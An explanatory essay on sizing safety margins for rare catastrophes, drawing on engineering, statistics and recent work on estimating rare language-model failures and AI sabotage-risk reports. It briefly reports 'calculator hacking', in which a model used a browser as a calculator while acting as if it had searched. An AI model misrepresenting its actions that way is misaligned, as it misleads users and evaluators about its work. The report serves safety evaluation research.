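# Why safety margins should grow as estimated catastrophe probabilities shrink

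## Estimates, thresholds and margins

To manage the risk of a rare disaster, analysts usually estimate its probability, and a regulator, agency or company decides how high a probability it will accept. The safety margin is the gap between the two, and it exists because estimates can be wrong. Bridge builders, nuclear regulators and space agencies have long argued over how large the margin should be, and developers of advanced AI now face the same question. One common view is that the margin should grow as the estimated probability shrinks.

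Suppose that analysts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and that the acceptable limit is one in a million. This thousandfold margin would be enough even if the true probability were 900 times the estimate, but it may not be enough if the argument behind the estimate could be flawed. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) considered a one-in-a-billion report and pointed out that its figure holds only if its argument is sound. Say there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which exceeds the limit even though nobody has found a mistake in the report.

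Ord and colleagues chose both one-in-a-thousand figures for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If the chance of a flaw were one in a million, the probability of catastrophe would be about two in a billion and most of the margin would remain. So we can't resolve the puzzle without knowing how often such arguments fail, and how badly.

### The terms

The stated estimate, *y*, is the probability of catastrophe that analysts report assuming their argument is sound, which is one in a billion in the example. The overall probability also accounts for the chance that the analysis is wrong, and is just over one in a million in the example. The risk threshold, *T*, is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept, here one in a million. The safety margin is the ratio *T*/*y*, here 1,000. A margin of 1 means the estimate equals the threshold.

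The words "of a given harm" matter because the importance of a small added probability depends on how bad the harm is. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, as Ord and colleagues remark, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

Relative error is the size of an error divided by the true value, so an analyst who reports 0.001 when the truth is 0.002 is off by half. The same absolute error can be trivial for a large probability and serious for a small one. Ord and colleagues contrast a correction from 10% to 10.001% with one from 0.001% to 0.002%. Both add a thousandth of a percentage point, but the second doubles the estimate.

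The relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 100%. An estimate ten times too low has a relative error of 90%, and one a thousand times too low has a relative error of 99.9%. These percentages are close, even though the second estimate is off by a factor a hundred times larger. The ratio of the overall probability to the stated estimate shows this difference clearly.

### Safety factors count load, not probability

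Engineers used safety reserves long before they calculated probabilities of failure. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will bear in use. This factor is a ratio of loads, and no general rule converts it into a ratio between the highest allowed probability of failure and the bridge's own.

In a worked example from Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a structure has an average strength of 50 units and bears an average load of 20. Strength and load both follow bell curves, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 10 and 4. The structure fails whenever load exceeds strength, which happens with a probability of 2.7 in 1,000. If only the spread in strength changes, the same formula gives a failure probability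 of about 1.6 in 100,000 for a standard deviation of 6 and about 2.7 in 100 for a standard deviation of 15. These two probabilities differ by more than a thousandfold, even though average strength is 2.5 times average load in both cases.

Toxicology has the same difficulty. Regulators commonly take a dose that did not harm laboratory animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people, allowing a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences among humans. Hansson explains in *Safety Factors* that this cuts the risk a hundredfold only if risk is proportional to dose. Nobody knows how risk relates to dose at very low doses.

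Usage does not settle whether a safety margin is a ratio or a difference. Hansson keeps "factor" for ratios and "margin" for differences, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, and nuclear-safety specialists writing for the OECD concede that "safety margin is a fuzzy term". For probabilities spread over many powers of ten, a ratio is more useful. A reader learns almost nothing from the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, which is 0.000000999.

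The physical safety factor has one advantage: extra steel may help even against a load that nobody foresaw. A margin in probability offers no such protection by itself, because analysts can widen it by revising *y* downwards, without changing the bridge. According to Hansson, engineers use safety factors against five sources of failure: unexpectedly high loads, poor materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Loads and materials often have usable statistics. The rest concern mistakes in the engineers' own understanding, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Doorn and Hansson concluded in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors and probabilistic analysis complement each other, with probabilistic analysis most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of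 safety measures.

### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as differences in strength between beams or changes in the wind. More data will not remove it, although *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that data can improve the estimate of how much things vary. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which Li and colleagues locate in the observer, who has simplified models and too few measurements. Better knowledge can reduce it.

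The figure of 2.7 in 1,000 accounts only for randomness, because the calculation treats the averages and spreads as known. An engineer who has tested only a few beams does not know these values. If the engineer believes the spread in strength is 10 when it is really 15, the true failure probability is ten times the calculated one, and the error cannot be detected from the calculation itself.

For a single event, the distinction between randomness and ignorance can disappear. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the example of one coin toss, where the randomness of the toss and doubt about whether the coin is fair combine into one uncertainty about the result. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with no clue as to which, the chance of heads on one toss is even, as it is for a fair coin. But the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin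 and 1 in 2 for the trick coin, because the same unknown determines every toss of the trick coin.

A decision about one possible catastrophe therefore needs both kinds of uncertainty in the overall probability. The stated estimate covers the randomness, and the margin has to cover whatever ignorance the analysts left out. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes how NASA analysts attach uncertainties to the inputs of a risk model and take the mean of the results. Some ignorance is thus already included in *y*, and a margin that covers it again counts it twice. But the mean cannot include an accident that nobody thought to put in the model. Unmodelled risk is the risk from causes that an analysis omitted or underrated.

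### Two claims about shrinking estimates

The view that margins should grow as estimates shrink conflates two claims. The first, about what to believe, is that the smaller the stated estimate, the larger the ratio of the overall probability to that estimate. The second, about what to permit, is that a decision-maker should require a larger ratio *T*/*y* before going ahead as the probabilities get smaller. The first claim can be true in a case where the second gives no reason to worry.

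Missing the same risk makes a small probability estimate wrong by a larger factor than a large one. An analysis might miss causes of disaster whose combined probability is one in a million, however safe the rest of the system becomes. If the stated estimate is one in 1,000, including those causes barely changes it. If the estimate is one in a million, the overall probability is twice as high, and if it is one in a billion, about a thousand times as high.

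The safety margin an estimate needs depends on the limit it must meet. Suppose the true risk is one in a million higher than the stated estimate. Analysts who report one in a billion are then wrong by a factor of about a thousand, but they still easily meet a limit of one in 1,000. That limit allows any stated estimate up to 999 in a million, so the required margin (the limit divided by the highest allowable estimate) is barely above 1. The margin rises to 2 at a limit of two in a million, where the stated estimate must be no more than one in a million, and to 11 at a limit of 1.1 in a million. At a limit of one in a million, only a stated estimate of zero would do, and below that no margin is enough. The required margin therefore grows as the limit tightens, but a smaller estimate under an unchanged limit needs no larger margin.

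Dezfuli and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to set a limit on calculated risk. They deduct an allowance for "unknown and underappreciated" accidents from the highest tolerable risk. This allowance, which they call a "safety performance margin", is a difference between probabilities, unlike the ratio *T*/*y*, and it shrinks as a spacecraft builds up a flight record.

Neither claim about shrinking estimates holds if the allowance is a multiple of the calculated risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) recommends multiples from zero, for systems with at least 125 flights or other operating cycles and a risk that has levelled off, up to nine, for novel systems built under extreme time pressure. With a multiple of four, the overall probability is five times the calculated one, so the required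 margin is 5 whether the threshold is one in 100 or one in a million.

Benjamin and colleagues justify the multiple by pointing to how engineers respond to accidents. After falling foam destroyed the space shuttle Columbia, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit, a precaution that also guards against damage from micrometeoroids. General repairs of this sort reduce the unmodelled risk along with the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues add that the reasoning fails if engineers remove only the specific events in a known scenario. The calculated risk then falls while the unmodelled risk stays the same, so the omission must again be treated as a fixed amount. Either kind of repair can make an estimate small, and a reader cannot tell from the estimate alone which one did.

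Some errors fit neither pattern. In the beam example, suppose the true spread in strength is 10% larger than the figure engineers use. Correcting the error nearly doubles a failure probability of 2.7 in 1,000 and roughly triples one of 1.6 in 100,000. The relative error grows as the estimate shrinks, though far more slowly than with a fixed omission. Both claims therefore depend on which errors dominate a given analysis and how those errors change as the stated estimate falls.

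### Where AI developers need margins

Dezfuli and colleagues quote a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is adequately safe for a particular use and setting. AI developers now publish arguments with a similar purpose. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". That verdict doesn't include a value for *y*, so readers can't compute a ratio from it.

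AI risk thresholds are seldom probabilities. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specific safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that these thresholds differ substantially between companies, and proposed using expected harm to set common ones for biological and cyber misuse.

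Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. A margin here is the distance between the model's measured ability and the level that triggers safeguards. It is more like the bridge's factor of 2 than a ratio of probabilities, and converting it into a probability raises the same problem.

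The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires providers of the most advanced models to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. Providers must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. They may give the risk estimate in words such as "moderate", and the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how it should change with the estimate.

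## What failure-free tests and extrapolation can show

The right size for a margin depends on the error it has to cover. The error statisticians understand best comes from having too little data. This error grows as probabilities shrink if the number of tests stays the same, but not if the number of tests increases enough to compensate.

### Counting failures

Suppose testers run a system *n* times, and each run independently fails with probability *p*. The number of failures averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The testers estimate *p* by dividing the number of failures by *n*, so their estimate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(*np*) when *p* is small.

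In *n* trials with failure probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *np*. A million trials therefore give about 100 failures if *p* is 1 in 10,000, and the relative standard error of the estimate of *p* is 10%. If *p* is 1 in a million, the same trials give one failure on average and the error is 100%. If *p* is 1 in a billion, the testers will almost certainly see no failures and estimate *p* as zero. Keeping the error at 10% would take 100 million trials for the one-in-a-million system and 100 billion for the one-in-a-billion system.

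Suppose the testers want a 95% upper bound on *p*, meaning a figure from a method that comes out too low at most one time in twenty. The bound is 4.7 times the observed failure rate after one failure, 1.7 times after ten, and 1.2 times after 100. If the observed rate serves as the stated estimate *y*, these multiples are the margins *T*/*y* needed to allow for sampling error. For a given number of failures, they are practically the same whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. But test budgets don't usually grow a millionfold when the target becomes a million times stricter. With a fixed budget, failures become scarcer as *p* shrinks, so the required margin grows, until the tests produce no failures at all.

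### When nothing fails

A clean record still supports an upper bound on the failure probability. If a system has probability *p* of failing each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can reject, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. A million clean trials therefore support a claim that *p* is below 3 in a million.

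For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 at that level takes 4,603 failure-free demands, or 4,602 in a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. Looser claims need fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, gives the example of a 5% limit at 90% confidence, which takes about 45 failure-free runs. A much stricter claim, of less than 1 failure in a billion hours, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or some 340,000 years.

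The bound depends only on the number of trials. After a million trials without a failure, it is 3 in a million, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a trillion. An estimate of 1 in a billion for such a system must therefore rest on other evidence, perhaps its design, and the test cannot rule out a risk 3,000 times as high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes this limit. Below a certain harm rate, which depends on the threshold and the number of tests an evaluator can run, finding zero harms is not informative evidence of safety. A system's harm rate depends on what the evaluator counts as harm, so a stricter judge who also flags borderline responses may raise it above that level.

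Developers who repair each failure they find may care more about the chance of a new kind of failure. According to *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), testers cannot usefully bound this chance before testing unless they assume something about how failures are distributed. A system could have a vast number of separate faults, each too rare to expect in a test, whose probabilities add up to nearly 1. Testers would then keep finding new failures, so the paper's method updates the bound as results arrive and stops testing only once the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

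All these formulas need trials that resemble real use. A million easy trials say little about hard ones.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation had to deal with probabilities this small decades ago, when computers took over the control of aircraft. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the total risk.

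Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such reliability directly. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, for a single failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very poor estimate.

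Engineers hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which take the failure rates of successive versions of a program, as programmers find and remove bugs, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight computer handling ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 in a million billion. If the line continued that far, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing would take this long even if the trend held across eleven powers of ten with no data, which is the model's most doubtful assumption.

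Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Programmers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long failure-free run.

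They also showed that, for an observer with no prior information, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. The chance of it running as long again without failure is therefore one in two, so even odds of a billion more failure-free hours require a billion already observed. Stronger conclusions require prior confidence from another source, and when the test is short, nearly all of the final confidence comes from that source.

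These tests are impossible because of the number of trials and the time each one takes. Butler and Finelli calculated that the same requirement would take only 16 days to check for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, but flight computers are nothing like that. Computing has since become far cheaper, and when Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after about 20 years, they agreed that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The weak point was now the test equipment and the means of judging whether each output was correct. They still thought that some requirements were impossible to demonstrate before use, and noted that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had needed a probability of failure on demand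 (the chance that it fails when called on once) of 1 in 10 million, while a newer design needed 1 in a billion.

How low a probability engineers can support depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want, so there is no single probability below which every estimate is worthless. Littlewood and Strigini rejected other authors' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a universal limit of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

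### Extending a curve beyond the data

Bridge builders estimate the risk of collapse by measuring loads and strengths, fitting a curve to the measurements and calculating how often an extreme load should occur. They can do this even when few bridges have collapsed, because every measurement helps determine the curve. But the estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are no measurements.

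If loads follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean and standard deviation, a load has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lying more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The distance is 4.8 standard deviations for a 1-in-a-million chance and 6.0 for 1 in a billion. Making the design a million times safer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, therefore takes less than twice the distance.

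This advantage disappears if the engineer must estimate the mean and standard deviation from only ten measurements. As in the earlier beam example, an error in the standard deviation distorts the estimated probability more for points further from the mean. If the true standard deviation is 50% larger than the estimate, loads exceed a point estimated to be 3.1 standard deviations above the mean about 20 times as often as the engineer thinks, and a point estimated to be 6.0 standard deviations above it about 32,000 times as often.

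Student's *t* distribution allows for this uncertainty. The engineer chooses the probability that the next load will exceed a level, then finds the value of *t* for that probability with nine degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of measurements). Multiplying this value by the estimated standard deviation and by √(1 + 1/10) gives the level's distance above the estimated mean.

| Chance that the next load is higher | Distance if mean and spread are known | Distance after 100 measurements | Distance after 10 measurements |
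|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 5.1 | 11.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 6.6 | 24.9 |

The distances are in standard deviations, which are estimated in the last two columns. If the estimated mean load is 20 units and the estimated standard deviation is 4, a beam meant to fail once in 1,000 loads needs a strength of 38 units, compared with 32 if those estimates were exact. For 1 in a billion, it needs 120 units, compared with 44. The margin in physical units must widen as the target probability falls, and it must widen much faster when data are scarce. With 100 measurements, most of the extra margin for scarce data is unnecessary, at least down to 1 in a billion.

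An engineer who ignores the uncertainty and builds to 44 units will report a failure probability of 1 in a billion. The *t* calculation gives about 1.4 in 10,000, which is 140,000 times higher. The same shortcut makes a reported 1 in a million about 700 times too low, and a reported 1 in 1,000 only about eight times too low. For this kind of error, the first of the two claims about shrinking estimates is true: the ratio of the overall probability to the stated estimate grows as the estimate shrinks.

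The *t* calculation still assumes that loads follow a bell curve, which ten measurements can't establish. A calculated failure probability depends mainly on the far ends of the distributions, where several formulas that fit the available data about equally well may differ enormously. Structural engineers call this the tail-sensitivity problem, which Ditlevsen (1994) discussed in *Distribution Arbitrariness in Structural Reliability*.

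Three common load distributions with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 illustrate the problem: the bell curve, the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the load follows a bell curve, and the Gumbel, which engineers often use for yearly maximum loads. Under all three, the chance of a load above 25 is about 11%, so an engineer would need a great many measurements to tell them apart at that level. The chance of a load above 40 is 3 in 10 million under the bell curve, 1.6 in 10,000 under the lognormal and 9 in 10,000 under the Gumbel. The choice of distribution alone makes the highest figure about 3,000 times the lowest. Ditlevsen proposed that building codes prescribe which distributions to use. Engineers can then compare designs on the same basis, but the prescribed distributions may still be wrong.

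Extra physical strength helps whichever curve is right, but with software there is often nothing to over-build and no smooth quantity to extrapolate. Littlewood and Strigini explained that programs fail because of particular combinations of events, and usually not because some measurable stress gets too high.

### Fat tails and unlimited losses

The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more drastic conclusion from the same mathematics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered a society unsure how widely the possible outcomes of climate change are spread. Economists call this structural uncertainty because it concerns the model itself. Averaging over the possible spreads turns a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve into a fat-tailed one such as Student's *t*.

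Probabilities fall much faster in the tail of a bell curve than in the tail of a *t* curve. Going from 6 to 12 standard deviations on a bell curve cuts the probability of a more extreme result from 1 in a billion to about 2 in a billion trillion trillion. On a *t* curve with nine degrees of freedom, doubling an already large distance cuts it by a factor of only about 500. Weitzman combined such a tail with a standard assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The losses then grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the expected loss is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected loss remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

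The main objection, made by Nordhaus (2011) in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, is that the infinity comes from the assumption about losses as much as from the tail, and that the result fails if the value of extra consumption has a ceiling even in the worst outcomes. Weitzman had accepted that a practical analysis needs some such cap, but held that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. The objection seems right about the infinity, but it doesn't affect the fattening of the tail, which is all that matters for safety margins. A risk threshold limits the probability of a defined harm, and a probability can't be infinite. The *t* calculation for the beam gives large but finite margins.

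### Rare behaviour in language models

Language models present both difficulties. They are complex software, and people send them billions of queries a day, so a response with a probability of 1 in a million occurs thousands of times daily. Test runs cost much less than they did in 1993, though, so developers can run a great many.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's large-scale attempt at direct counting. Researchers take past conversations with an older model, have a new model write the next response, and count the misbehaviour. A sample of about 700,000 with no failures would put an upper bound of 0.4 in 100,000 on the failure rate. The team claimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur at least 2.9 times in 100,000, because it assumed that auditors need ten examples to reliably notice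 a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear even in a million simulated ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

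Testers can learn more from a given number of runs by making failures more common. In importance sampling, they sample more heavily where failures are likely, then give each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) did early work of this kind on language models, estimating how often a model would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics problems, where failures cluster in certain regions, to distinguish a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.999% of the time.

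Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated probabilities of harmful responses of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Direct sampling would have found 0.05 harmful responses on average with the same number of samples. But each estimate applied only to one exact wording of a query. When the researchers had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of a query, the probability could change by several powers of ten. In one case it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure may well be accurate for its wording, but it would greatly understate the risk when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

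In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a small probability in steps. They first estimate how often a response is moderately bad, then what fraction of those responses are worse, and so on, and multiply the results. Three steps of 1 in 10 give 1 in 1,000, and no step needs many samples. With as few as 200 runs, they measured how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

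All of these methods require observing some failures, or at least near-failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. This required the kind of smooth quantity that ordinary software lacks, which they found in the randomness of language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time still has a small probability of complying, which researchers can calculate or estimate by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability.

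The researchers take the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points will often lie close to a straight line, as they do in the tail of a Gumbel distribution. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 forecasts the score of the most dangerous query among 100,000.

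In the main experiments, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is the error a margin has to cover, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

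Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in up to 500,000 queries, with one response per query. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. A developer relying on such a forecast would want a margin of at least 20 to cover a typical underestimate. The error was measured only for deployments up to 500 times larger than the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating to a deployment a million times larger, and nobody has measured the error at that scale. The experiments also drew test queries and later queries from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when one fails.

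*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the straight line gives a wrong forecast. This happens if the tail curves, and the forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies. It also happens if users send a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set happens to lack, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries, however well it fits them. For all eleven models in the study, the method underestimated the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word.

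If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves so that the highest scores would follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the average squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and 60. The gain on the toxic prompts was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3 for the one model they report in detail. In an example they chose because the original error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low before training and within a factor of two afterwards.

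## Multiplying small probabilities together

Most very small estimates come from multiplication. Nobody can count disasters that happen once in a million years, but engineers can test how often a pump fails to start. If a disaster requires several such failures at once, they can multiply the probabilities. Six events at 1 in 10 give 1 in a million, and nine give 1 in a billion. Each factor is large enough to measure, or at least to argue about, but the errors in the factors multiply too, and the result can be far too low if the failures tend to happen together.

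### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the consequences. It branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail, and each branch has a probability given that everything earlier on the path has happened. Suppose a factory has a fire about once in ten years, the sprinklers fail in 1 fire in 100, and the fire brigade comes too late for 1 in 10 of the fires that the sprinklers miss. Multiplying along the path gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 each year that the factory burns down.

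A fault tree runs backward, from a failure to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and if they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone. If these are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each one does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. When the causes' probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer. If the sprinklers fail whenever the pump breaks or someone has closed the valve, and each has a probability of 1 in 200, the probability of sprinkler failure is about 1 in 100. The analyst can then put that figure on a branch of the event tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how analysts could adapt both kinds of tree to AI.

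### How errors build up

An expert who puts a factor at 1 in 10 may easily be two or three times too high or too low. These errors are easier to follow in logarithms, because multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. Suppose that each factor is lognormal with a median of 1 in 10, and that its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add, so the logarithm of a product of *k* factors has a standard deviation of σ√*k*.

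With σ = 1, a single factor has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 5.2 of its median. The 90% range widens to a factor of 56 for a product of six factors and 139 for a product of nine. Six errors of a factor of 5.2, all in the same direction, would multiply to nearly 20,000, but independent errors partly cancel.

Errors in the factors don't cancel in the mean. A true product ten times the estimate raises the average far more than one a tenth of the estimate lowers it. With *k* factors, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(*k*σ²/2), which for σ = 1 is 1.6 for one factor, 4.5 for three, 20 for six and 90 for nine. An analyst who multiplies six medians of 1 in 10 reports 1 in a million, but the overall probability is 20 in a million. With nine factors, the analyst reports 1 in a billion, but the overall probability is 90 in a billion. These multiples are too high because a lognormal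 factor can exceed 1 and a probability cannot. Capping each factor at 1 reduces the 20 to about 17 and the 90 to about 67.

So when an estimate shrinks because the analyst has added more uncertain factors, the margin *T*/*y* has to grow to cover this error. But a one-in-a-million estimate that rests on a single factor with the same σ needs a margin of only 1.6.

This correction does not apply if the reported number is already a mean, as it is for the NASA analysts whom Dezfuli and colleagues describe. When errors are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means. Each of the six factors here has a mean of 0.165, so the mean of their product is 2 in 100,000. Multiplying that by another 20 would count the same uncertainty twice.

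A "best guess" may be lower than both the mean and the median. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) says that experts asked for a central value tend to give the mode, the single most likely value. For a lognormal factor with σ = 1, the mean is 4.5 times the mode. Multiplying the modes of six such factors gives a figure thousands of times lower than the mean of their product.

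Errors may also share a source. If one expert judges all six factors and is too optimistic by one standard deviation on each, the product is about 400 times too low. With independent errors, one standard deviation of the product is a factor of only 12. When errors are shared, the spread grows with *k* instead of √*k*, and multiplying the mean probabilities of the steps no longer gives the mean probability of the chain. Suppose one expert puts each of six steps at 1 in 10 and an equally credible one says 1 in 2. Averaging their views step by step gives 0.3 for each step and 0.07% for the whole chain. But the first expert's estimates imply 1 in a million for the chain and the second's imply 1.6%, so the average is 0.8%, about eleven times higher. An analyst has to average the products, because the correct mean can't be recovered from the averaged steps.

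### When safeguards fail together

The product can also be wrong even when every factor is right. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent. But they may run on the same power supply, or the same technician may have set both wrongly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once.

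The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause, and that whenever this cause occurs, every safeguard in the group fails. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability-software company, notes that the model in its basic form neglects independent failures that happen to coincide. Including them, the probability that two safeguards both fail is

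β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

where *p* is the failure probability of each. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the shared cause contributes 5 in 100,000 and coincidence adds a little under 1 in a million.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 5% | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 5.1 in 100,000 | 51 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.0 in 100,000 | 50,000 |

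Adding a third safeguard lowers the true probability of catastrophe by less than 2%, because the shared cause disables it too. But an analyst who assumes the safeguards fail independently will report that it made the system a thousand times safer.

Improving the safeguards has a similar effect. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, ignoring a β of 5% makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 6. At 1 in 1,000 the factor is 51, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 500. With β fixed, this factor is roughly β/*p*, so it rises without limit as the safeguards get better.

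The remedy is to include β in the estimate. The margin then has to cover only uncertainty about β, so it need not grow as *p* falls, as long as β stays the same. If β turns out to be 10% instead of 5%, the probability that both safeguards fail roughly doubles, whether each fails 1 time in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so a margin of 2 would be enough in both cases.

Dependence between events causes less error at an OR gate than at an AND gate. If five independent causes each have a small probability *p*, the chance of at least one is about 5*p*. If they always occur together, the chance is *p*, so assuming independence overstates the risk, but by a factor no greater than the number of causes. The error at an AND gate has no comparable limit, because the true probability can be anything up to that of the least likely event.

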